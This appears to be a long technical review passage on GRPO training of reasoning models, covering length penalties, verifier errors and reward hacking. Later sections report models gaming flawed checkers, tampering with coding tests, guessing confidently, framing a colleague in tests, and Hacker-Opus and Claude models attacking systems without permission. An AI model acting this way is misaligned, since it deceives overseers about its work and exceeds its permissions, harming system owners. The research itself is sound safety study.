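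Dai and colleagues think that the penalty removed reasoning before the model had learned to do without it. A more specific cause may be the groups in which every answer is correct. These become more common as accuracy rises, and in each of them the length signal is at full strength no matter how small the penalty is. The habit of answering briefly may then carry over to hard questions. The team also noticed that very easy training questions made answers shrink rapidly, as one would expect if this explanation were right.

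GRPO-λ keeps the length penalty in exactly the groups that GR3 discards. This is compatible with the explanation because GRPO-λ limits the penalty to a fifth of each batch, so length can't dominate the reward as the model improves. But Dai and colleagues did not report how many groups were entirely correct, so the cause remains uncertain.

Answers can also shrink without any length penalty, as they did under plain GRPO in the audio study discussed earlier. That study, *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, limits length in its own method with a reward term $1-|o|/L$, where $L$ is a fixed reference length. Raising the weight of this term from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered accuracy by about one point on each of three benchmarks. The team attributes this to the stronger penalty compressing the reasoning too much.

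### Shorter answers without lower accuracy

GR3 has some of the best published results for mathematics. Li and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They chose the largest $\alpha$ for which a correct answer of average length almost never got a negative advantage early in training.

| Benchmark | Before training | Plain GRPO | GR3 |
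|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4%, 13,213 tokens | 57.1%, 11,079 tokens | 60.1%, 7,923 tokens |
| AIME 2025 | 39.4%, 14,032 tokens | 44.7%, 12,540 tokens | 46.9%, 8,582 tokens |
| MATH-500 | 92.1%, 3,994 tokens | 92.1%, 5,006 tokens | 94.0%, 1,764 tokens |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 37.7%, 11,496 tokens | 42.4%, 10,956 tokens | 41.6%, 7,504 tokens |

GR3's answers were shorter than plain GRPO's on every benchmark, and its accuracy was higher on all but the coding test. Li and colleagues suggest that shorter answers concentrate the training signal on the steps that matter. Truncation may also have contributed to the higher accuracy, since training cut answers off at 16,384 tokens and shorter answers reach that limit less often.

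With a smaller $\alpha$, a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote longer answers without becoming consistently more accurate. With $\alpha=1$, its answers were much shorter, but training improved its accuracy less.

Length control is harder when rewards are graded, as they are for writing or open-ended advice. Two answers may then differ so little in quality that a small length adjustment decides which one GRPO reinforces. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) applied GR3's formula to stored groups of answers to open-ended questions. The formula reversed the sign of 11.73% of the advantages when the rewards were graded, but only 0.30% when they made the same rewards binary.

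Their alternative, QGLAS, computes advantages from quality alone and then adds a bonus:

$$\tilde A_i=\hat A_i+\lambda_g h_i.$$

The factor $h_i$ lies between 0 and 1. It is positive only if the answer has a positive advantage and is shorter than the average answer with a positive advantage, so length can never reverse the sign of an advantage. If every answer in a maths group is correct, all advantages are zero and QGLAS would add no bonus. The weight $\lambda_g$ is larger when the favoured answers are close in quality.

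Weng and colleagues compared the methods on two models, at settings that made answers about a third shorter than training on quality alone did. GR3 kept 75.5% of that training's quality gain on one model and 70.2% on the other, while QGLAS kept 102.0% and 98.4%. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' own tests on chat, where GR3 halved the length of GRPO's answers and scored slightly higher. The two teams used different training questions and benchmarks. Creative writing also dominates Weng and colleagues' average for the smaller model, and that model's instruction-following score fell under every method.

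### Guessing on hard questions

Zhang and Zuo's GRPO-LEAD experiments show most clearly that a length reward can change what a model does when it can't solve a problem, even without lowering accuracy. They started from the same 7-billion-parameter model as Li and colleagues and trained it for about 200 steps on roughly 9,000 mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem and a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

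The researchers first added the length reward. They then added a weighting rule that strengthens the push towards correct answers on hard questions and away from wrong answers on easy ones. Finally, they added a score of −1 for wrong answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 pass@1 | AIME 2024 length (tokens) | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.1% | 6,990 | 29.2% | 7,113 |
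| Length reward | 43.8% | 5,275 | 30.8% | 5,210 |
| With difficulty weighting | 45.8% | 5,323 | 32.5% | 5,437 |
| With −1 for wrong answers | 47.0% | 6,104 | 34.5% | 6,308 |

After training with the length reward, the model's answers were about 25% shorter than before training, and its pass@1 was slightly higher. Zhang and Zuo had no plain GRPO model to compare it with, because they lost theirs when a rented server shut down. Plain GRPO might also have shortened answers. It cut the same model's AIME answers by 11% to 16% in Li and colleagues' runs, which had a higher length limit. Zhang and Zuo also chose their checkpoints partly by performance on AIME 2024 problems, so AIME 2025 is the fairer test.

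The weighting rule has a side effect in combination with the length reward. If a share $p$ of a group is correct, the rule multiplies positive advantages by $w(p)$ and negative ones by $w(1-p)$, where

$$w(p)=0.4+\frac{1.1}{1+e^{10(p-0.75)}}.$$

When every answer in a group is correct, the rule multiplies positive advantages by 0.48 and negative ones by 1.50. The negative advantages all belong to answers that are longer than average. The rule is meant to punish failures on easy questions, but here it penalizes longer correct answers about three times as strongly as it rewards shorter ones, relative to their original advantages.

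The largest change was on the hardest third of AIME 2025, the last five problems of each of its two exams. Zhang and Zuo sampled 32 answers to each problem and counted how many finished within the limit.

| Model | Finished answers out of 32 | Correct answers out of 32 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.230 |
| Length reward | 13.9 | 1.3 | 0.172 |
| With difficulty weighting | 14.6 | 1.3 | 0.156 |
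| With −1 for wrong answers | 7.7 | 1.5 | 0.355 |

With the length reward, the model finished an average of almost 12 more answers per problem, but only 0.4 more were correct. Precision, the share of finished answers that are correct, fell from 23.0% to 17.2%. These figures don't match the averages beside them, probably because Zhang and Zuo calculated precision for each problem and then averaged the results. Precision calculated directly from the averages fell more steeply, from 45% to 9%, and recovered only to 19% after the last change.

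Some of the new wrong answers may come from complete but mistaken reasoning that the limit would previously have cut off. But the model was now giving answers that had very little chance of being right, which suggests guessing. Pass@1 doesn't show this because it scores wrong and unfinished answers the same, though a confident wrong answer may well be worse than none for someone relying on the model.

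Models have an incentive to guess even without the length reward. If wrong and unfinished answers both score 0, even a 1% chance of being right makes a guess before the limit worthwhile. Zhang and Zuo blame the guessing on this scoring combined with a tight limit. Without the lost model, we cannot tell how much guessing plain GRPO would have produced.

### How −1 for wrong answers rewards unfinished ones

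Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 matters here only because an answer can also be left unfinished, which Zhang and Zuo score 0 in the diagram of their method. If an answer would be right with probability $P$, finishing it has an expected reward of $P-(1-P)=2P-1$, so finishing is better than running out of tokens only if $P$ is above one half. Subtracting the group's mean shifts both rewards equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

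The change reduced guessing, as intended. On the hardest problems, finished answers fell from 14.6 to 7.7 while the number of correct answers rose slightly, so precision more than doubled, from 0.156 to 0.355. Answers also became about 15% longer across AIME.

Zhang and Zuo do not discuss a side effect that follows from these scores. Suppose a group of eight has two correct answers, five wrong ones and one unfinished one. Ignoring the small length term, the rewards sum to −3, so their mean is −0.375. Their standard deviation is

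$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times1.375^2+5\times0.625^2+0.375^2}{8}}\approx0.857.$$

| Outcome | Advantage if wrong answers score −1 | Advantage if wrong answers score 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.60 | +1.73 |
| Wrong | −0.73 | −0.58 |
| Unfinished | +0.44 | −0.58 |

The unfinished answer gets a positive advantage, so GRPO makes all of its thousands of tokens more likely. This happens whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. If seven answers are wrong and one is unfinished, the unfinished one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only correct answer in a group of eight gets under plain GRPO.

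On questions it usually fails, the model could therefore learn to write until it reaches the limit. The longer answers and the drop in finished answers are consistent with this, but a model that simply guessed less would produce the same figures. Letting the model say it can't solve the problem, and also scoring that 0, would discourage guessing just as much, with much shorter answers.

Zhang and Zuo also trained a 14-billion-parameter model, which improved from 42.9% to 53.9% on AIME 2025 while its answers shrank from 10,046 to 8,668 tokens. Neither change can be attributed to the length reward alone, because the model first learned from another model's solutions to 13,000 problems, and for the last 140 steps the team replaced the length reward with a penalty for repeated phrases. The shortening in mathematics did not carry over to coding tasks, where the model's answers were 9% longer than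 the starting model's.

### Short answers as training examples

Tang and colleagues left length out of the reward and shortened answers between two stages of reinforcement learning. They sampled several answers to each question from the model they had just trained and kept the shortest correct one. They then used the same model to identify redundant passages in that answer and removed them. Finally, they trained the original base model to imitate the edited answers, a form of self-distillation.

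The trillion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 84.2% to 88.1% on AIME 2026, and it also improved on all six other mathematics benchmarks. On AIME problems that the finished model and four other recent models all solved, it used 6,368 tokens on average, less than half as many as the others.

Imitation avoids the problem with all-correct groups because it never penalises a correct answer for being long. A question whose answers are all correct supplies one training example. Selecting the shortest correct answer can still favour lucky guesses. If a quick guess is right 5% of the time, 20 such guesses have a 64% chance of including a correct one, which would probably be shorter than any full solution. The higher accuracy suggests that this was not a serious problem here.

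In the later stage that taught the model three answer lengths, the team sorted the training questions into three difficulty levels, with limits of about 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. The reward again had no length term, but an answer that reached its limit lacked the required ending and could not earn the full reward. The limit works like a severe penalty on answers that reach it and no penalty on shorter ones. Harder questions had higher limits, whereas Li and colleagues tested single thresholds.

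After training at three lengths, the model scored 1.8 points lower on AIME 2026 and 2.6 points lower on the February 2026 HMMT contest than the model from the previous stage, even at its longest setting. Both models had the same extension to their context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop partly to a shortage of very long training examples and partly to interference from the two shorter settings. A run that trained only the longest setting would distinguish between these explanations.

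## What the model learns when the checker makes mistakes

The calculations so far mostly assume that the verifier scores every answer correctly. Real verifiers make mistakes, and GRPO reinforces whatever they accept. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of these mistakes and concluded that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error.

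### Accepted errors and rejected answers

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. Programs that compare answers with a key mostly produce false negatives, because a correct answer can take a form the program doesn't recognise, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers. Test suites for code tend to produce false positives, because a wrong program may pass every test if none of them covers its error.

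Language models used as judges usually accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while a language-model judge had a false-negative rate of 16.2% and a false-positive rate of 33.6%.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Let $f_+$ be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and $f_-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the answer is correct, a correct answer earns the reward with probability $1-f_-$ and a wrong one with probability $f_+$. The difference is

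$$J=(1-f_-)-f_+=1-f_+-f_-.$$

$J$ is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for a coin flip, and negative for a verifier that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones. On MATH-500, $J$ is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the judge.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how this factor enters GRPO. If the policy is correct with probability $P$, the average reward is $q=f_++JP$. In a large group, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers is then

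$$\mathbb E[\hat A\mid\text{correct}]-\mathbb E[\hat A\mid\text{wrong}]=\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

Suppose the policy solves a question 25% of the time, and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. Then $J=0.7$, $q=0.275$ and the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.447. A correct answer gets an average advantage of $(0.8-0.275)/0.447\approx1.18$ and a wrong one gets $(0.1-0.275)/0.447\approx-0.39$. With a perfect verifier, they would get 1.73 and −0.58. The verifier's errors shrink both average advantages by about a third but don't change their signs.

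The analysis predicts that accuracy rises when $J$ is positive, drifts when it is zero and falls when it is negative. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with random errors added to the test results, and accuracy changed direction where predicted. They also argue that, for any positive $J$, errors change only the speed of learning and not the final accuracy, but this holds only with unlimited training. After two passes through the data at $J=0.3$, accuracy was 14.6% or 16.0%, depending on which type of error was more common, compared with 20.8% without errors. With a KL penalty, even unlimited training may not close the gap, because the policy settles at a point that depends on $J$.

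The run with more false positives had the lower of those two scores, although $J$ was the same. The formula may explain this. A verifier that accepts 60% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones has $J=0.3$, and so does one with the two rates reversed. When the policy is right 10% of the time, the gap between correct and wrong answers is 0.62 for the verifier with more false positives and 0.89 for the one with more false negatives. When the policy is right 90% of the time, the two values swap. False positives should therefore do more harm on hard tasks, and false negatives more on easy ones. This could explain why Mitsuhashi and colleagues, cited in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026), found false negatives more damaging on GSM8K, which is fairly easy.

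### How much random error training survives

Some models can learn despite many random errors in their rewards. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the trainer reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. Reversing 40% leaves $J=0.6-0.4=0.2$, which is small but positive. When half were reversed, $J$ was zero and the model learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although $J=0.4$ should only slow learning, so $J$ alone can't predict whether a given model will learn. These runs used PPO, but the argument about $J$ also applies to GRPO.

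The effect of verifier errors also depends on whether they reverse whole groups of rewards or single ones. Plesner and colleagues found that reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than two points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by three to five. Zero-advantage groups may explain the difference. If all eight answers in a group are correct and the verifier reverses every reward, the rewards are still equal, so the advantages are still zero and the group has no effect. If each reward instead has a 10% chance of reversal, 57% of such groups contain at least one reversed reward. When exactly one is reversed, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, so training discourages it although it is correct.

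Wrong answer keys are less random than reversed rewards. Zhu and Kang built keys from a model's own mistakes, so training rewarded answers the model already tended to give. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the keys were of this kind and 9.8 points lower when all of them were, a modest loss given that almost all the keys were then wrong. Each bad key rewards a different mistake, so no single habit earns the reward on every question.

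### Errors that the model can trigger

A checker's error does much more harm when a single habit of the model triggers it on every problem. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums of several decimal numbers, where a program can compute the true answer. They added one artificial flaw at a time to an otherwise perfect checker and trained two models with groups of four. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems.

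| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
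| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the accepted word was "Certainly", the models mostly kept their normal working and added a polite opening. Nearly every answer then earned the reward, which left the groups with zero advantages, so accuracy stopped improving. When the word was "python", the models wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output. Training thus replaced correct arithmetic with a habit that almost never gave the right answer.

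To predict which flaws cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured each phrase's "conditional advantage", the average advantage that answers containing the phrase would get from a perfect checker. They then trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, choosing a different three-word phrase for each run and using a checker that accepted any answer containing it. Four of these runs show the pattern.

| Accepted phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
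|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases associated with correct answers spread during training and limited further learning. A common phrase associated with wrong answers caused a collapse, while a rarer one disappeared before it could become common. The starting model matters because it affects how often a phrase appears. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw that ruined the base model had no effect on it.

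The "python" flaw also did little harm when the checker accepted such answers only half the time. Egashira and colleagues do not explain this. Gupta and Joshi attribute it to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity depends on true correctness, so it is the same however often the flaw operates. A simpler explanation is that a habit that earns the reward half the time loses its advantage once ordinary answers are right more than half the time. If the checker accepted such answers 80% of the time, the advantage would last longer, and in that run the Qwen model did begin to collapse before recovering after about step 100. This explanation doesn't account for why the model didn't develop the habit at the start, when only about a fifth of its answers were correct.

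Consistent false negatives did much less damage because a model can learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The OLMo model learned to write English that the language detector misclassified.

The team also used a perfect checker for some training steps. Using it on one step in ten prevented most of the loss from flaws that only limit learning, but preventing the "python" collapse required it on every second step. In most cases the models kept the accepted habit and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

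### Why one accepted error matters most on hard questions

False positives make up a larger share of the rewarded answers when correct answers are rare. With the error rates from the worked example, 27% of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong on a question the policy solves 25% of the time, and 93% are wrong on a question it solves 1% of the time.

Random false positives reinforce a different mistake each time, so their effects partly cancel, but a habit that the verifier always accepts is reinforced every time it appears. Suppose the policy never solves a question, but 1% of its answers contain such a habit. About 15% of groups of 16 will include at least one of these answers, usually only one, and GRPO will reinforce it as strongly as it would a lone correct answer. Gupta and Joshi point out that Mroueh's analysis of how GRPO amplifies success also applies to accepted errors.

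When a question has both correct answers and accepted errors, either can win. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived the condition for the errors to gain ground. Let $h$ be the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and let $\bar s_C$, $\bar s_E$ and $\bar s_R$ be the average gradients of the log-probability over correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. When training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, $h$ grows if and only if

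$$(\bar s_E-\bar s_C)\cdot(\bar s_C-\bar s_R)+h\,\lVert\bar s_E-\bar s_C\rVert^2>0.$$

The first term is positive if the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favour the accepted errors, and negative if those changes move the policy away from the errors. The second term is never negative and grows with $h$, so errors that are already common tend to spread further. In a small simulation, correctness kept rising when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. It rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell from the beginning when 50% were.

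### When the reward and the true score part

A model may take hundreds of training steps to discover a flaw in the checker. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to find a logical rule that explains why some toy trains go east and others west. The checker tested only whether the proposed rule labelled the given trains correctly, so the model could pass by listing the eastbound trains without stating any rule.

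For comparison, the team scored the same answers with a stricter checker that renamed the trains first, so that a list of names would fail but a real rule would still pass. The two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the training reward kept rising while the stricter score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. When the team used the stricter checker for the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

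Helff and colleagues also tested finished models and found the same shortcut in several trained on verifiable rewards but in none of the others. GPT-5 nano used it on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks. Their claim that the behaviour is specific to this kind of training calls for some caution, because they had to presume how the closed models were trained. Two of the three Olmo models trained on verifiable rewards also never used the shortcut. The third, a version of the 32-billion-parameter model with a longer reinforcement learning stage, used it 13 times in 1,000 tasks.

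Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request. A program can list every possible request, so it can determine exactly which features of a request caused the decision. This let them compute a true score for every training answer, which measures how closely the features the model cites match the actual causes. The true score was 0.731 before training, and the table shows its value after 150 steps with different rewards. Two values come from two runs.

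| Reward used in training | Final true score |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Exact score under slightly outdated rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 |
| Exact score, with each feature misread 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Exact score, with each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Exact score, with each feature misread 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Correct decision only | 0.714 |
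| Whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The last reward did not penalize citing irrelevant features, so the model learned to cite almost everything. In the first of its two runs, the training reward ended at 0.940 on new cases while the true score fell to 0.667. The reward for a correct decision failed because nearly every answer was already right, which left 137 of the 150 steps with no learning signal.

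The paper says that random misreading only weakens the signal, but with 15% and 30% noise the model ended below its starting score. This result doesn't contradict the analysis of $J$, which assumes a reward of 1 or 0 with the same error rates for every answer. Here the noise affected individual features within a graded score, so it could change which of two answers scored higher on average.

Before training, the team also measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two prepared explanations. Outdated rules changed many scores but rarely their order, and they did no measurable harm. The reward that ignored irrelevant features lowered the true score by about 0.22 in the original runs. When the team repeated the experiments with other models and software, that reward lowered the true score in all ten comparisons, but by only 0.02 to 0.10, so the direction of the effect is much better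 established than its size.

### Why the training record cannot reveal the errors

Most training runs have no exact score to compare with the reward, and Moya and colleagues prove that the records of a run cannot replace one. Suppose that every accepted answer is correct in one case and half of them are wrong in another, but the verifier gives the same scores in both. The model, rewards and gradients would then be identical, so no method that uses only these records could distinguish the two cases. For the same reason, no such method can guarantee fewer accepted errors without sacrificing correct answers. The proof doesn't rule out catching errors by reading the answers, because a knowledgeable reader adds information about what is correct.

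Checking a sample of accepted answers can supply that information. Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits according to rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. After GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers on new problems, but only 2.2% were correct. Their method audits some of the accepted answers and corrects the update to make the errors it finds less likely. Before applying this correction, it removes the part that would slow the growth of the reward. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

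The task made the failure unusually easy to cause and to fix. Each prompt contained a wrong answer with the right last two digits, and the model's initial training had taught it to copy that answer in 30% of cases. The errors were therefore all similar, so correcting the audited ones also reduced the rest. Audits would probably help less if the errors were more varied.

### Language models as judges and step scorers

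Rewards for open-ended answers often come from a language model that checks each answer against a list of criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three more capable models, not used in training, evaluated the results.

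| | Weak judge, medical | Strong judge, medical | Weak judge, science | Strong judge, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that wrongly credit a criterion | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Judgements that wrongly deny a criterion | 6.8% | 3.2% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| New credits that the panel rejected during training | 39% rising to 65% | 15–21% | 63% rising to 75% | 19–28% |

The first two rows are shares of all judgements, so they can't go directly into the formula for $J$. The last row covers criteria that the judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. A credit counts as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. Wrong credits became more common during training with the weak judge but showed no upward trend with the strong judge.

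Part of that rise could occur without exploitation. Once a model stops improving, most new credits come from chance differences between checkpoints, and a weak judge will get many of those wrong. But results on a separate medical benchmark also point to real harm. With the weak judge, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas with the strong judge it was still rising at the end. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes, such as crediting a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

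A simple yes-or-no judge can fail much more abruptly. Gupta and Joshi describe a run by Zhao and colleagues in which 94% of the model's outputs became a short, generic opening phrase that the judge accepted as a correct answer. In an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers. GRPO cannot recover from this state, because the advantages are all zero when the judge accepts every answer in a group. Retraining the judge on known weaknesses prevented these collapses, but a new search found more inputs that it wrongly accepted.

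Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, have similar weaknesses. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on scores from one, then rephrased the trained model's answers without changing the reasoning. According to Gupta and Joshi, the rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward, so a large part of what the model had learned was a style that scored well. Agrawal and colleagues, who developed VeriGate, used a process reward model as the only reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31%.

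### Random rewards that raised test scores

*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Rulin Shao and colleagues, reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. This is surprising because a completely random reward has $J=0$ and should teach nothing. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the Qwen model's gains mostly vanished on AIME 2025.

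*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping, which can favour what a model already tends to do. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the upper limit for a token with a probability of 0.02 is 0.024, but for a token with a probability of 0.90 it is 1.08, which no probability can reach. Random rewards raise and lower each token's probability equally often, but clipping stops the increases only for the unlikely token, so likely tokens gain on average. This Qwen model therefore used more of the code-style reasoning it already used, which often led to correct answers.

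Contamination is another explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, by Mingqi Wu and colleagues, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third paper, *Exploration vs. Exploitation*, argues that the clipping effect is too small to matter. It also reports gains from random rewards on some models outside the Qwen family and links those gains to the strength of the starting model.

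Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Contamination seems to best explain why the gains were large on an old benchmark that the model had probably memorised and small on a recent contest. It doesn't explain how random rewards would bring out memorised solutions, so clipping or some other mechanism may still play a part. The contamination problem extends well beyond random rewards, because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. Such a model's improvement on an old benchmark is weak evidence about the verifier's quality.

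### Tampering with tests

In some coding tasks, the model can change the program or files that determine its reward. It may then break a verifier that worked correctly at first.

Wu and Tang studied a task that allowed tampering. The models' early attempts to tamper failed and they went back to solving the problems, but they later tried again and succeeded, most readily when honest solutions seldom earned a reward. Gupta and Joshi report that one model, Phi-4-mini, ended up tampering in 99.9% of its answers and solving 1.2% of the problems. GRPO would encourage this shift to tampering because it gives large advantages to rare successes.

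Wu and Tang then identified a pattern in the model's internal activations that correlated with taking shortcuts, and reduced the advantage of answers where this pattern was strong. Tampering fell to 24.9%, and the share of problems solved rose to 12.0%.

A model can also learn to tamper before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa and colleagues trained six models on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained tampering. Two of them, both from the Qwen family, began to tamper within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without that earlier training, two of eight models learned to tamper, and their true performance stalled but did not collapse. These samples are too small to show how much the examples raised the risk of tampering, but they suggest that a few bad examples can make its effects worse. Removing training solutions that passed the tests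 without solving the problem prevented the inherited tampering.

### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, reports that models which learned to exploit coding rewards also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. MacDiarmid and colleagues first told models about possible exploits, either in the prompt or through training on artificial documents, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the exploits worked. They call the wider misbehaviour emergent misalignment because nothing in the training rewarded it directly.

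Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They trained two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models with DAPO. When the prompt described the exploits but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them under most settings. When information about the exploits came only from artificial documents, the Olmo models learned to use them but the GPT-OSS models did not.

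Wider misbehaviour followed much less consistently. Among Olmo models that had learned from documents alone, the highest average rate of misbehaviour across six tests was 12.8%. Most of that came from one test, in which the model framed a colleague in 65% of cases. Some of the change also had other causes. Training on the documents made two of the models misbehave more before any reinforcement learning, which had not happened in Anthropic's study. A comparison model also misbehaved slightly more after training on the same tasks with the exploits disabled.

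*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a clearer connection between exploiting the reward and wider misbehaviour. Misbehaviour increased at about the time that models began to exploit the reward, and it did not increase in models that never did so. The effect almost disappeared when the training prompts presented exploiting the reward as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. This suggests that the wider change depends partly on whether the model has learned to treat the exploit as misconduct. But training models on documents that presented the exploit as acceptable did not prevent the effect, even though the models then described it as acceptable when questioned.

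Anthropic later trained a model called Hacker-Opus to exploit rewards and placed it in simulations of recent incidents in which AI models had attacked computer systems without permission. According to *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, the model carried out unauthorised attacks in all the simulations, while the version from before this training never did. Ordinary alignment tests showed little sign of a problem. The study tentatively calls reward hacking in training a "plausible risk factor" for the real incidents.

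Evidence from the incidents themselves is weaker. Anthropic investigated four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. In the most serious case, the model repeatedly explained away signs that its targets were real. Anthropic found no single cause for this in the model's training, and such reasoning did not become more common during the reinforcement learning runs it examined. Hacker-Opus shows that learning to exploit rewards can lead a model to make such attacks, but it does not show that this caused the real incidents.

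## Unwanted behaviour that a correct answer check does not catch

Even a verifier that never makes a mistake can miss unwanted behaviour if it only compares final answers with a key. A model can write unreadable reasoning, reach the right answer through errors or state a guess with full confidence without losing any reward. Training may then make these problems worse without anyone noticing, because accuracy keeps improving.

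### Reasoning in two languages

DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning. Its rewards did not depend on language, and its base model had learned from text in both. When DeepSeek trained the later DeepSeek-R1, it added a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words in the reasoning}}.$$

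*DeepSeek-R1* reports a test of the language consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model's reasoning became steadily less consistent in language during training. The reward kept consistency stable and left accuracy in mathematics about the same, but slightly lowered accuracy in coding. DeepSeek used it anyway because people prefer readable output. The test model was much smaller than DeepSeek-R1, so the effect on accuracy at full size is uncertain.

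When every answer in a group is correct, GRPO turns tiny differences in language-consistency score into full-sized advantages, as it does with length rewards. When every answer is wrong, the language reward reinforces the wrong answers whose language is most consistent.

Readable reasoning also needs a clear structure. Tang and colleagues had to add a hand-designed reward to get their 104-billion-parameter model to organise and check its reasoning. Their trillion-parameter model began to number its steps without one, but it also made informal remarks that probably came from internet forums. In one example, it could not make sense of a problem and wrote that it would "wing it and go with 2".

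### Correct answers from unsound reasoning

If a model guesses 2 and the answer key also lists 2, the guess earns the same reward as a careful derivation. GRPO can strongly reinforce such lucky guesses on hard questions, but unsound reasoning also occurs on questions that a model often gets right.

Son, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, measured how common it is. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO answer each question in Minerva, a set of university-level problems, 32 times. For each of 126 questions, they picked the two correct answers whose reasoning was most and least similar to that of the other correct answers. Annotators then judged the reasoning in both without knowing which was which.

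| Judgement | Most similar to the others | Least similar |
|---|---|---|
| Sound throughout | 47% | 31% |
| Contains an error but corrects it | 31% | 34% |
| Unsound | 22% | 35% |

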